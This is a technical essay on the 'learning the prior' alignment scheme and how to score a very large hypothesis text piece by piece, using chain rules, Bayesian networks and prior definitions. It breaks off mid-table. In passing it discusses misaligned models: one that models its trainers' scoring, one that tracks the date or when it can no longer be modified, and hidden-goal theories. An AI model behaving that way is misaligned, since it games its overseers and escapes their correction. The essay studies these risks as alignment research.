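# Scoring a very large hypothesis piece by piece in learning-the-prior schemes

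## What learning the prior is, and why its hypothesis grows too long to read

Learning the prior is a proposal for training AI systems to generalize from past data to new questions as a well-informed person would. *Learning the prior* (Paul Christiano, 2020) set out the idea, and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Beth Barnes, 2021) explained a simplified version. The scheme searches for a text of background claims about the world, called the hypothesis or z. A good z seems plausible to people before they see the data, and assuming z is true helps them predict the data.

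Nobody has a working version of learning the prior. Barnes told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that she knew of no version that "actually seems like it would work", though the direction seemed right to her.

### The trouble with fitting a network directly

Christiano starts from a dataset D of questions x with known answers y, and a second set D* of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. D might hold several years of forecasts with their outcomes, and D* questions about the coming years. The ordinary method is to fit a neural network to D and run it on D*. But many functions fit D equally well, and which one the network learns depends on accidents of the training procedure, such as a bias towards small weights or towards whatever function the optimiser reaches first. These biases act as a prior, because they determine the network's predictions wherever the data don't. Christiano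 thinks none of them comes close to the beliefs of a person who had learned everything they could from D.

The result could be dangerous as well as inaccurate. On the AXRP podcast, Barnes described a network that has learned to work out how its trainers will score it. Such a network does at least as well on D as one that models the world honestly. It does better where D contains labelling mistakes, because it reproduces them. Nobody knows what it would do on questions that people can't check.

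Christiano's scheme is for the case where D contains billions of examples, too many for a person to read. If D were small, we could hire someone to read all of it and then answer the questions in D*.

### The scheme step by step

1. People make two kinds of judgement. Looking at a candidate z, they say how plausible they find it, which gives the human prior P(z). Looking at z together with one question x from D, they take z as true and say how probable the recorded answer y is, which gives the likelihood P(y | x, z).
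2. Developers train models to imitate both kinds of judgement, since people cannot supply the millions of judgements that a search needs. A model that imitates human judgements in this way is a predictor.
3. A search looks for the text z* with the highest value of

   log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all pairs (x, y) in D.

As the search moves to new candidates, people judge samples of those too, and the developers keep retraining the predictor.
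4. People use z* to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A final model learns to imitate their answers and then answers the remaining questions.

The objective in step 3 is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a 2022 exposition of the scheme, derives it. Someone who could read all of D would rate each z in proportion to P(z) times the probability of all the answers in D given z. If the answers are independent once z is fixed, that probability is a product with one term per question. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so nobody has to think about more than one data point at a time.

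The predictor is trained to match human judgement, not the truth about D. One commenter worried that the predictor, being large, would store facts about D in its own weights and make z unnecessary. Christiano answered that this would not improve its score, because it is rewarded for matching what a person would say about y after taking z as true. A fact about D helps only if it is in z and changes what that person would say, so whatever the system learns from D has to be in z.

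### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like, and no breed guide exists. In D every husky happens to stand on snow, while in D* some stand on grass. Here z is a set of written instructions for labelling pictures. One candidate describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. Another is to write "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is mostly white. Both work equally well on D, so fitting a network to D does not favour the first.

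Invented figures show how the objective separates the two rules. Suppose D holds 200 husky photographs, and labellers given either rule assign the correct label a probability of 0.95 each time. Each rule then scores 200 × log 0.95, or about −10.3 nats, on these photographs. A nat is the unit of log probability when the logarithms are natural, and corresponds to a factor of about 2.72. Asked beforehand, the labellers put the wolf rule at one in a thousand and the snow rule at one in a million, so the labellers' log priors are −6.9 and −13.8. The totals are −17.2 and −24.1, so the wolf rule wins by 6.9 nats, all of which come from the prior.

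Data could have had the same effect if D had contained the right pictures. Suppose labellers following the snow rule give "husky" a probability of 0.01 for a husky on grass. Each such photograph in D would lower the snow rule's log-likelihood by about 4.6 nats relative to its rival, so two of them would outweigh the thousandfold difference in prior plausibility. An error in the prior score therefore does little harm on points that D can settle. It does the most harm on points where D provides no evidence, and the scheme exists because D* may contain many of them.

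Barnes acknowledges that the example is artificial. In practice, someone would give the labellers a breed guide or let them study D for an afternoon. The scheme is worth the effort only when no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to learn from a few examples.

### Who does the generalising

A husky on grass is still a new kind of picture, and in this scheme a person uses z* to apply the lesson of the snowy photographs to it. The models only predict more human judgements of the same kind as those they trained on. The predictor of plausibility is given texts like the ones people have just rated. The predictor of likelihoods is given questions from D paired with current candidates for z, and people have judged a sample of those pairs. The final model answers questions from D* after training on a random sample of D*. Each model's inputs are independent and identically distributed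 (IID) with its training inputs, so developers can always estimate its error by asking people to judge a few more.

A reader of the original post asked whether this merely moves the problem back a step, since the imitating model has the same odd built-in biases as any other network. Christiano replied that people can label as many random questions from D* as the training needs, and that networks do fine under those conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo then pointed out that training can miss rare failures. Suppose a model trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. If it gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time, it has about a 90 per cent chance of giving none during training and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano conceded that the argument yields only "a bound on average quality" and that failures too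 rare to turn up in training need some other remedy. He defended the scheme on the grounds that without it developers would not even get the right behaviour on average, because they would not know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one.

The bound also assumes that data come from a fixed abstract distribution. *Notes on Learning the Prior* objects that real data do not, and that a model might learn to track the date or to recognise when its developers can no longer modify it. The questions it gets in deployment would then differ from its training questions in a way that random sampling does not remove. This objection seems right, and it limits how much safety we can claim for the scheme. Whether z* is the text that a person would have chosen is a separate question, which depends on whether anyone can compute P(z).

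### From a few pages to a library

In the simplest version of the scheme, the hypothesis z is a few pages long. Christiano imagines it containing some explicit forecasting models, a handful of background assumptions, and guesses at various quantities. A person can read that in one sitting and judge how plausible it is.

A few pages cannot hold much. Christiano notes that a forecaster working from them would do worse than someone who had spent years practising on D. The scheme's real competitor is a large network fitted to all of D, and if that network's predictions are clearly better, developers have a strong reason to use it despite its odd preferences. To compete, the scheme must learn roughly what the network learns from D, and z has to hold all of it because everything learned from D must pass through z. Christiano pictures a competitive z as a full library of books containing facts and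 heuristics.

Barnes expects that writing out everything a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text. She is even less sure about subjects for which people have no natural aptitude, such as how proteins fold, because it is unclear how any text would convey the knowledge. Christiano mentions a z of trillions of words in his post, and reading just one trillion words at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 7,600 years. In a later reply under the post, he lowered his estimate and wrote that he expected z* to be about as large as the network's set of parameters, since those parameters already condense D and the scheme only has to match them. For a modern network, that is still far more than anyone could read, which is one reason he and others have considered forms of z other than plain text.

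There is little direct evidence. The nearest experiment is in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026), where one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to raise the second model's reward without changing its weights. As in Christiano's scheme, whatever is learned has to appear in readable text. In two of the three test settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights directly. Biddulph and colleagues suspect that some strategies are hard to put into words, though they also think better methods would narrow the gap. The instructions were short and the rewards were deliberately flawed, so the result bears only loosely on libraries, but it fits the expectation that a short text falls behind. A commenter noticed the resemblance to imitative generalisation and knew of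 no experiments on imitative generalisation itself.

### Two ways of working with a text nobody can read

Christiano's post proposes to handle a library-sized z with either of two existing methods for putting hard questions to people with limited time.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a form of amplification in which a person answers a hard question by putting a series of easier subquestions to the current model and combining the replies. The model then learns to give that answer directly, so it can better assist with harder questions in the next round. If all goes well, it ends up approximating the work of a very large team of people. A second model, the "human predictor", learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines replies, so that people need to do only a small share of this work. When a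 document is too long for one person to read, the person looks at small parts as needed and hopes to reach subquestions that depend on isolated facts. The paper's experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-coded algorithm stood in for the person, and Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

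In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and each can challenge particular steps in the other's case until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to judge. In a debate about a likelihood, they argue over what to predict about x if everything in z is true, quoting the few passages of z that bear on it. Barnes told AXRP that in a debate about the prior, one debater would point to some part of the text and argue that it is unreasonable and should lower the score. She also explained that debate needs something like z because a debater may make a claim supported only by long experience, such as that certain physics problems are better solved using energy conservation than forces. Without z, the debaters would have to go back through the training data every time such a claim came up. Learning the prior goes through the data once and produces a text that debaters can cite later.

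### Using the text and judging the text

*Notes on Learning the Prior* states that the two methods help much more with using z to answer questions than with judging P(z). A person may need only a small portion of z to answer one question. Someone labelling a photograph of a grey, wolf-like dog, for example, can look up the entries on such dogs and ignore the rest, as with an encyclopedia. P(z), however, is a judgement about the whole text, and a person can still work with only a small portion at a time.

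Suppose z has ten million passages and the husky question calls for five of them. Leaving the others unread does not harm the label, provided that none of them bears on huskies. But a plausibility score based on the same five passages would be nearly worthless. The search optimizes whatever the objective measures, so a passage that no one checks for plausibility is selected only for whether it helps to predict D. The snow rule does help. So does a passage Barnes described on AXRP, which is simply an instruction to copy the output of some big neural network. That passage gets the training answers right and brings back everything the scheme was meant to avoid. Only a low prior score can keep it out, so the score has to reflect that passage wherever it appears in z.

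Christiano partly answers the worry about unread passages. He considers a z so long that a model produces its i-th word on request, and supposes that some word affects answers on D* although no question in D called for it. The model that evaluates the prior then has an incentive to look up that word to show that z is more complicated than it needs to be, so every word should be scrutinized during training. He adds that this scrutiny can be implicit, as long as it happens somewhere in the enormous tree of subquestions that amplification implies. This answer addresses whether the process reaches each passage, but not how to combine the findings from ten million passages into one number.

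The likelihood avoids this problem because the objective already writes it as a sum with one small term per question, so a bad judgement on one photograph spoils only one term. The prior, however, is a single term for the entire library. If a passage in the first volume contradicts one in the nine-hundredth, each may look sensible to the person who reads it, and there may be no question in D that requires both. Someone who could consider both passages together would rate the library lower.

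## Choosing the form of the hypothesis and what its prior score means

When z is too long for anyone to judge as a whole, its plausibility has to come from judgements of its pieces, each small enough for one person or one run of the predictor to judge. What counts as a piece depends on the form of z. Researchers have proposed forms ranging from plain text to the weights of a neural network, and some are much easier to divide than others. They have also used "prior" for more than one quantity, so it matters which one the judgements of the pieces should produce.

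### Plain text and separate statements

Plain text is the easiest form to divide, because any sentence or page can serve as a piece, and people need no special tools to read it. But a sentence can lose its meaning outside the book it came from. Nobody can say how plausible "it sheds heavily in spring" is without knowing what "it" refers to. Geoffrey Irving points to a similar problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). Whether a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog depends on what "husky" and "fluffy" mean. Irving would like people to be able to question the source of z about each term separately.

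He also writes that nobody believes a "wall of text" is the right form for z. He prefers a network that produces statements, likely with a probability attached to each so that z can include uncertain claims. Statements make cleaner pieces than prose because each is true or false by itself once its terms are clear. But a person shown "huskies shed twice a year, probability 0.7" has to judge whether 0.7 is a reasonable degree of belief, rather than whether huskies shed twice a year.

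### Text on demand, trees and codes

Christiano's model Mz produces the i-th word of z on request, so nobody has to store the text. He still thought that flat text in this implicit form was "unlikely to be workable", because a careless choice of representation would make Mz's job too hard. He did not explain why, but one difficulty is that to return word number 600 billion, Mz has to know which sentence falls at that position, and this depends on the length of everything before it. The word also has to fit its neighbours, which Mz produces in separate calls. Nor can a judge score a single word by itself, because the judge needs the sentence around it and perhaps a definition from another volume, and the position numbers don't show where to look.

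He was more optimistic about a tree, which he took from his earlier work on approval-maximizing representations. The top of the tree is a complex object described in terms of slightly simpler objects, which have their own descriptions, and so on down to snippets of text that a person can understand in five seconds. Each description has at most 1,000 parts. A learned code compresses each description into one symbol, and these symbols become the parts of descriptions at the next level up. Unpacking a second-level symbol yields up to 1,000 first-level symbols, and unpacking those yields up to a million snippets. Four levels are enough for a trillion snippets, but Mz only has to unpack one step at a time.

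A tree gives a judge better pieces than a numbered text does. Each piece is one symbol with its immediate unpacking, and the symbol above it supplies the context. But the compression loses information. Christiano would train the code by asking people whether an unpacked description is a good reconstruction of the original, so the code can drop details that they don't expect to need. If two distant branches disagree about whether huskies have double coats, and the symbols above them omit that detail, nobody judging the upper levels can find the contradiction. People's approval of a reconstruction also shows only that the summary is faithful, and the hypothesis it summarizes may still be absurd.

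The fullest version in the 2020 post adds a compact code, a list of numbers from which Mz produces the whole text on request. Christiano introduced it because Mz is too large for the model that predicts likelihoods to take as input, and because searching over short codes is easier than searching over long texts. For scoring, the code is the worst of these forms. One number in it may affect passages throughout the library, so a person could not judge any part of the code plausible or implausible. People can judge only the text that the code produces, and they still have to decide how to divide that text.

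### Whether z has to be larger than the network

In a discussion under Christiano's post about whether z should be so large, jon_crescent described a "distilled core assumption", that the important information in D fits into a much smaller z, as the laws of physics summarise the movements of the planets. The post seemed to do without this assumption by using amplification to handle an enormous z. jon_crescent doubted that this worked, because amplification uses trained models, and if those models have to generalise from D to D*, the scheme relies on the kind of machine generalisation it was meant to avoid.

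Christiano accepted the assumption and lowered his estimate of z* to roughly the size of the network's parameters. His reply came about a year after the post, according to *Notes on Learning the Prior*. He had imagined that z would be much bigger than a network and that some model would condense it, but he had "generally moved away from that kind of perspective". He now expected that z* would have to reflect the structure of the network that developers would otherwise have fitted to D. He was unhappy with this conclusion because people have to be able to reason with z, and a z that competes with the network may look a lot like the network's weights. He thought finding such a z would be really hard, and that the task might just restate the original problem.

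Christiano still thought that Mz could escape jon_crescent's objection, because if the evaluator looks up every word of z in training, no word is used for the first time on D*. jon_crescent agreed about Mz but worried about the models that read it, which would learn to imitate people on D and then have to work on D*. Christiano replied that developers should train separate models for the two sets, or one model on both, and should never train a model on D and then run it on D*.

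jon_crescent then asked why amplification should go through Mz at all when it could consult D directly. He suggested an answer himself. If z is much smaller than D, developers pay the cost of condensing D only once, but without that saving he saw no clear advantage either way. Christiano answered that a process with access to D would still have to work out what to learn from it, and do so at least as well as an ordinary network. jon_crescent found this compelling but not decisive. The exchange leaves little reason to want a z far larger than the network.

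A smaller z is still too long to judge as a whole. Christiano wrote that for now he was considering people with plenty of time to study a z as large as the weights, and that he expected the extension to people with limited time to be "straightforward". He gave no argument for this, and his confidence seems misplaced, because the extension faces the difficulty that *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes in judging P(z) from small portions.

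### Annotated weights

If z is going to resemble the weights anyway, it could contain them. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a z made of a neural network together with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search adjusts weights and notes together. Barnes argues that this form lets people leave some of the work inside black boxes. She imagines a blind person labelling photographs, who would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel if z were only text. Given annotated circuits for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, they would only need to check which ones were active. The written part of z could also be much shorter, and the search could start from a network that developers had already trained on D.

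A piece of this z is a circuit with its note, and the judge must check whether the note correctly describes the circuit and whether what the circuit does makes sense. The first check is necessary because a search could label the snow detector "husky detector" without making predictions on the training data D any worse. Barnes relies on the prior to prevent this. Someone who sees a "snow detector" set off a "husky detector", with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, can reject the connection as implausible. But they need to see both circuits and the link between them, so a single circuit is too small a piece. Barnes adds that it is unclear what annotations would let a person evaluate how plausible a whole computation is.

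Irving thinks that z consisting of a network's weights is "a likely endpoint". In his picture, the network produces statements only when someone asks for them. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says the scheme may then become a version of Microscope AI, a proposal in which researchers train a network, use interpretability tools to extract what it has learned, and never use the network itself to make decisions. Barnes had already noticed that the two approaches converge. They still differ in that imitative generalisation searches directly for something people can understand, while Microscope AI tries to extract it after training.

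The prior score is harder to define when the hypothesis is a set of network weights with no stored list of statements. Two people who question the same network will collect different statements with different probabilities, so a definite score needs a rule about which statements count. *Notes on Learning the Prior* counts every statement the model can produce, which defines the score, but nobody could write out the full list.

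### What the prior score measures

With that rule, the most direct reading of P(z) is the probability that all the statements in z are true together:

P(z) = P(s₁ and s₂ and … and s_N)

On the conjunction reading, P(z) is the probability that every statement in z is true. One statement that is certainly false makes P(z) zero and its logarithm minus infinity, however good the rest may be. Long texts also get tiny probabilities without containing any obvious errors. A thousand independent statements, each 99 per cent likely, are all true with a probability of about 0.00004. Tiny probabilities do no harm, because the search only has to compare candidates, and Christiano suggests that people may find it easier to give the ratio of two candidates' priors than to give either prior alone. Zeros are a problem because they make some candidates impossible to rank. If people are certain that one passage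 in a text is wrong, that text scores no better than one with a million such passages.

A z generated by a network could easily contain contradictions. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which a language model moved step by step from one sentence to another. Two consecutive sentences along the way were "i can't do it" and "i can do it". If the same z contained both, the probability of their conjunction would be zero. Attaching a probability to each sentence would fix this if the network's probabilities for the two summed to one, but nobody has shown that they would.

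People may not report the probability of the conjunction even if developers want it. *Summary for the Alignment Newsletter* describes the judgement as how likely the background model is to be accurate. Many people would call a good encyclopedia accurate even though they are sure it contains a mistake. They would then give a high score to a text whose conjunction has a probability close to zero, and a predictor trained on their answers would learn to do the same.

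Christiano himself had a different quantity in mind. He wanted z to be a whole set of uncertain beliefs, such as "R0 is uniform between 2 and 3", where R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. In that case, Christiano wrote, the prior of z is really "the KL between the prior and Z". KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If z(w) is the probability that z gives to a possible state of the world w, and P(w) is the probability people gave it beforehand, then

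KL(z ‖ P) = Σ z(w) log [z(w) / P(w)],

where the sum runs over all possible states. The prior score is minus this number. Christiano did not say which of the two distributions comes first. The order here is the usual one for approximating a Bayesian update. The divergence is zero when z only repeats what people already believed, and it grows as z becomes confident about things they doubted.

Suppose people thought every R0 from 0 to 10 equally likely. Then "R0 is uniform between 2 and 3" has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from their prior. The statement "R0 is between 2 and 3" has a prior probability of 0.1, so its score under the conjunction reading is also 2.3 nats. Whenever z assigns probability 1 to some statements and otherwise leaves people's beliefs unchanged, its KL divergence equals minus the log of the conjunction's prior probability. The two scores differ when z assigns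 its statements probabilities below 1.

It is debatable whether the scheme uses such a z. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that the 2020 post also describes z as the set of assumptions, models and estimates that works best on past data, which sounds like one best guess. It also questions how the procedure, as people have described it, could produce anything other than a single most probable z.

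The description length of z is the number of bits needed to write z in some chosen language, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion about whether z is true. A prior based on it halves the probability of z for every extra bit. If the language encodes each piece separately, the lengths of the pieces add up to the length of the whole, and nobody has to consider how one piece bears on another.

A z with three statements shows how much these quantities can differ. The statements are "A husky is a wolf-like dog", "Huskies pull sleds" and "A greyhound is a skinny dog". Labellers treat them as independent and give them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. For the KL divergence, suppose z gives them independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so it disagrees with the labellers only about greyhounds. For the description length, suppose each word takes 10 bits, so the 15 words take 150 bits, or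 104 nats. Suppose someone then replaces the sled statement with "Huskies are reptiles", which the labellers are certain is false.

| Prior score, in nats | Original z | z with "Huskies are reptiles" |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability that all three statements are true | −1.02 | −∞ |
| Minus the KL divergence | −0.37 | −0.37 if z gives the new statement probability 0, −∞ if z gives it any other probability |
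| Minus the description length | −104 | −104 |

The penalty is infinite because the labellers are completely certain. If they allowed one chance in a million that huskies are reptiles, the conjunction would score −14.6. The KL row shows that attaching probabilities lets z include a false claim without penalty, as long as z also marks the claim as false. Description length stays the same because both versions of the second statement have three words.

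The choice of score also matters because Christiano's argument that an evaluator will look up every word of z works only if needless material lowers the score. Every word lowers a score based on description length, but if z is scored as a conjunction, a statement lowers the score only when the rest of z leaves it in doubt. That may be enough for an ideal judge, because a statement that people already took for granted cannot change an answer on D*. But a statement that people find 99 per cent likely lowers the score by only 0.01 nats, which is a weak reason to search for it among ten million passages.

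### A current design that uses description length

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing a system called Scientist AI, which also weighs explanations of data by a prior and a likelihood. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes one part of the system that generates theories about cause and effect and another that answers questions by averaging over those theories. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to express it. Theories can be any length, but a long one must fit the data much better than shorter ones to keep a significant probability. Bengio and colleagues expect this prior to favour a world model built from many small causal mechanisms, each involving as few variables as possible. They also expect it to work against theories with hidden goals, since 10 extra bits of instructions for an agent would divide the prior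 by 1,024. That is 6.9 nats, about the same as the labellers' thousandfold preference for the wolf rule over the snow rule.

The current version of the design keeps this preference for short theories. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define the prior over joint assignments of true and false to a vast set of statements, together with the causal models that could explain them. They require every causal model to start with a probability above zero, and they want the prior to be broad and neutral, such as one biased towards short descriptions. Neutral means that a hypothesis gains or loses weight only according to how well it explains the data, regardless of the effects of using the resulting system.

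Scientist AI thus avoids having to ask people how plausible a library is, but its prior depends instead on the language in which the theories are written. The snow rule, "the lower half is mostly white", is about as short in English as "the dog is large, fluffy and wolf-like", but it would be far shorter in a language of operations on pixels. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the choice of language an important question and leaves it open. When a commenter likened Christiano's scheme to a prior over computer programs, he replied that the person, with the help of amplification, is like the programming language and z is like the program. A language in which plausible claims were always short would give description lengths that match human judgement, but designing one would first require knowing which claims people find plausible.

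## Writing the prior as a sum over parts: when it is exact and when it fails

If P(z) is the probability that every statement in z is true, log P(z) always equals a sum with one term per piece, much as the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per question. But judges have to know nearly the whole text to supply the terms of this sum. If each judge reads only one piece, the resulting sum is exact when the pieces are independent, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

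### The chain rule

The probability that two statements are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose z consists of N pieces, z₁ to z_N. Let B be the last piece and A everything before it. Then

P(z₁ … z_N) = P(z₁ … z_N₋₁) × P(z_N | z₁ … z_N₋₁).

The factor P(z₁ … z_N₋₁) is the probability of a text one piece shorter, so the same step applies to it, and so on until only z₁ remains. Taking logarithms gives the chain rule:

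log P(z) = Σ log P(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁), where the sum runs over all N pieces.

Each term is a conditional score, the log probability of a piece given that the pieces before it are true. The rule holds for any order of the pieces and requires no assumption about how they are related. If the pieces before a term cannot all be true together, that term is undefined, but P(z) is zero anyway.

So judgements of the parts determine the prior over the whole, provided that the judge of each part takes all the earlier parts as true. With ten million passages, each judge would have to consider about five million earlier ones on average. Judging every passage this way would take about 50 trillion passage readings, while one person reading the library from beginning to end would need only ten million.

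Rohin Shah suggested using the chain rule in a debate, and *Learning the smooth prior* includes his example. One debater puts P(z) at 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half of the text and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other agrees on the first half but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹, for a total of 10⁻²⁴. They keep splitting whichever part they disagree about until they reach a single sentence. This finds the disagreement quickly, taking at most 24 splits for ten million passages.

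The debaters reach the sentence "a husky is a type of dog". One debater gives it a probability of 0.99, arguing that this is its probability in isolation and that nothing else in z materially changes it. A person can easily check the first claim, but the second is about everything in z. Shah accepted that a person could not settle the second claim immediately and expected further debate to do so. Irving answered that neither of them knew what that debate would look like or whether a person could check it.

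Shah also made a slip in the final term by conditioning the sentence on all the other pieces, including later ones. The chain rule conditions only on earlier ones. Suppose z contains the same unlikely claim twice, and the claim's prior probability is 0.001. Each copy is certain given the other, so if judges score each piece against all the rest, both copies score zero and the claim incurs no penalty. The chain rule gives −6.9 nats to the first copy and zero to the second. A search that used Shah's version could avoid the prior's penalty on any absurd claim by writing it twice.

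### Adding up separate scores

The cheap alternative is to have each judge score one piece without seeing any others and then add up the results. This gives Σ log P(zᵢ). Subtracting it from the chain rule shows the error:

log P(z) − Σ log P(zᵢ) = Σ log [P(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁) / P(zᵢ)]

Each term on the right is how much, in nats, the earlier pieces raise or lower the log probability of zᵢ. If the pieces are independent, every term is zero and the sum of the pieces' separate log priors is exact. That sum is too low if the pieces support one another and too high if they conflict. Reordering the pieces can change the individual terms but not their total.

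Irving's example has four ways of saying that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, plus the statement that tomatoes are usually red. He supposes each statement has a probability of about 0.9. The four husky statements are nearly equivalent, so the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Tomatoes have nothing to do with huskies, so adding the tomato statement multiplies the joint probability by 0.9. The table compares his example with three larger sets of statements.

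| Statements | Probability that all are true | Product of the separate probabilities | Error of the product, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four husky paraphrases at 0.9 | about 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.32 too low |
| The same four and the tomato claim at 0.9 | about 0.81 | 0.590 | 0.32 too low |
| 1,000 paraphrases of one claim at 0.99 | about 0.99 | 0.000043 | 10.0 too low |
| 1,000 independent claims at 0.99 | 0.000043 | 0.000043 | none |
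| 100 claims at 0.99, each that a different ticket will lose a 100-ticket lottery with one winner | 0 | 0.366 | infinitely too high |

The error from a repetition can be much larger than 0.32 nats, because it depends on how unlikely the repeated claim was. The labellers' log priors were −6.9 for the wolf rule and −13.8 for the snow rule. If z states the wolf rule twice in different words, the sum over parts comes to −13.8, which erases the wolf rule's advantage over the snow rule. A search could avoid this by never repeating a claim. But the scoring would also favour leaving out anything that supports a claim already in the text, such as an explanation or a worked example, because the sum counts the full log prior of each part as if it stood alone.

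Conflicts between passages are more dangerous, because a search for high scores tends to find texts that the sum overrates. Suppose two passages each have a probability of 0.5, but the probability that both are true is only 0.01. The sum gives the pair −1.4 nats, while the correct score is −4.6. If the passages help with different questions in D, the search can keep both with a smaller penalty than their disagreement warrants.

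### The average error

Information theorists have a name for the average size of this error, the total correlation. Let x be a pattern of true and false for all N statements, and let P(x) be the probability that people give to that pattern. Then

total correlation = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / (P(x₁) × … × P(x_N))],

where the sum runs over all patterns. This is the KL divergence between people's actual beliefs and what those beliefs would be if every statement kept its own probability but had no connection with the others. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the statements are independent.

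If the four husky paraphrases are treated as exactly equivalent, they must be all true or all false. They are all true with probability 0.9, which gives an error of −3 log 0.9, or 0.32 nats, and all false with probability 0.1, which gives an error of −3 log 0.1, or 6.9 nats. The weighted average is 0.98 nats, about 70 per cent of which comes from the all-false case.

The total correlation is therefore a poor guide to the error in a prior score, because it averages over every pattern of true and false statements, while the error depends only on the pattern in which all of them are true. For the paraphrases, the total correlation is three times the error. It can also have the wrong sign. For the lottery tickets it is positive, as it must be, although the sum over parts makes it look far too probable that all the tickets lose. A low total correlation would be reassuring if someone had picked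 the text's statements at random, but the search picks them for their score.

### How little the separate scores determine

Without knowing how the statements are related, someone who has only the separate probabilities can still set limits on the probability of the whole. A conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable member. For the lower limit, let pᵢ be the probability of statement i. At least one statement is false with a probability of at most Σ (1 − pᵢ), because adding up the individual chances of error counts any overlap more than once. Together these give

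max(0, 1 − Σ (1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(z) ≤ min pᵢ.

For four statements at 0.9, the limits are 0.6 and 0.9, a fairly narrow range, and the product, 0.656, lies near the bottom of it. For a thousand statements at 0.99, the individual chances of error add up to 10, so the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 0.99. The lottery shows that zero is possible, since adding nine hundred more statements to a hundred that are never all true cannot make them all true. The same separate judgements are therefore compatible with any logarithmic score from −0.01 down to minus infinity.

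The lower limit is useful only when people are extremely sure of each passage. For it to guarantee a probability of at least one half that all ten million passages in a library are true, the average chance of error per passage must be at most one in 20 million. Few passages in a real library are that certain, and a library limited to such passages would be unlikely to improve anyone's predictions.

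*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes independence and complete dependence as two extremes and supposes that the true joint probability lies between them. This is reasonable for statements that tend to be true together, but the joint probability can also be lower than the value for independence, as it is for the lottery tickets and for texts with hidden contradictions.

### When each statement depends on only a few others

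Many statements depend on only a few others in the text. For example, the plausibility of "Huskies shed heavily in spring" depends strongly on whether huskies have thick double coats and whether dogs with double coats shed in spring. Someone who accepts both will hardly change their mind on learning how fast huskies run or what they eat. A judge can therefore score the shedding statement after reading just those two, even if it comes at the end of a very long text.

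A Bayesian network is a way of recording such relationships. It is a diagram with an arrow to each statement from the statements on which it directly depends, called its parents, and the arrows never form a loop. Write Paᵢ for the parents of zᵢ. If the parents all come earlier in the order and the other earlier statements make no difference once the parents are known, then P(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁) = P(zᵢ | Paᵢ), and the chain rule becomes

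log P(z) = Σ log P(zᵢ | Paᵢ).

This sum is still exact. If no statement has more than five parents, each judge reads at most six passages, and scoring ten million passages takes at most 60 million readings instead of 50 trillion. The sum also handles paraphrases. The judge of the second husky statement reads the first one as its parent and gives the second a probability close to 1, so the repetition barely lowers the score.

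Scoring a text takes less information than building a whole Bayesian network. *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2022) gives the standard definition, in which the network determines the probability of every combination of values. A statement with five parents therefore needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of true and false parents. The prior score uses only the probability given that all five parents are true, because z asserts all of them.

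That saving disappears if z attaches probabilities to its statements and the prior score is a KL divergence. The divergence still splits into one term per statement, but each term is an average over every combination of truth values for the earlier statements. Twenty earlier statements have more than a million combinations. If five parents per statement are enough to capture both people's beliefs and those in z, the judge is back to 32 cases. That is possible but tedious, which is a reason to have z state its claims outright.

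Bayesian networks suit the human prior in one respect, which is that they can describe what a person believes. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) defines its probabilities as those of a person with certain background knowledge. Whether a statement about coats is a parent of one about shedding then depends on how that person reasons. A vet and someone who has never owned a dog could need different diagrams for the same text. Developers would therefore have to decide whose beliefs the predictor should imitate before deciding which passages to show each judge.

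Someone also has to find the parents. As *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse* (2019) explains, a network is correct only if each item is independent of all its other predecessors once its parents are known. A judge who has read six passages cannot check this, because it is a claim about the passages that the judge has not read. If a passage in another volume does matter, the term is wrong by

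log [P(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁) / P(zᵢ | Paᵢ)].

Such errors can matter even when each one is tiny. If the omitted passages would have lowered every score by a millionth of a nat, the total for ten million passages would be 10 nats too high, which is more than the wolf rule's lead over the snow rule.

### The order of the statements

The chain rule gives the same total for every order, but some orders make the terms much easier to judge. Suppose z says that huskies are sled dogs, have thick coats, have a lot of stamina and are used to living in groups. Labellers who have never heard of huskies give the first statement a probability of 0.5. They give each of the other three a probability of 0.9 if huskies are sled dogs and 0.3 if they aren't. Given whether huskies are sled dogs, the labellers treat the three traits as independent.

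| Position | Sled claim first | Sled claim last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sled dogs: 0.5 | Thick coats: 0.6 |
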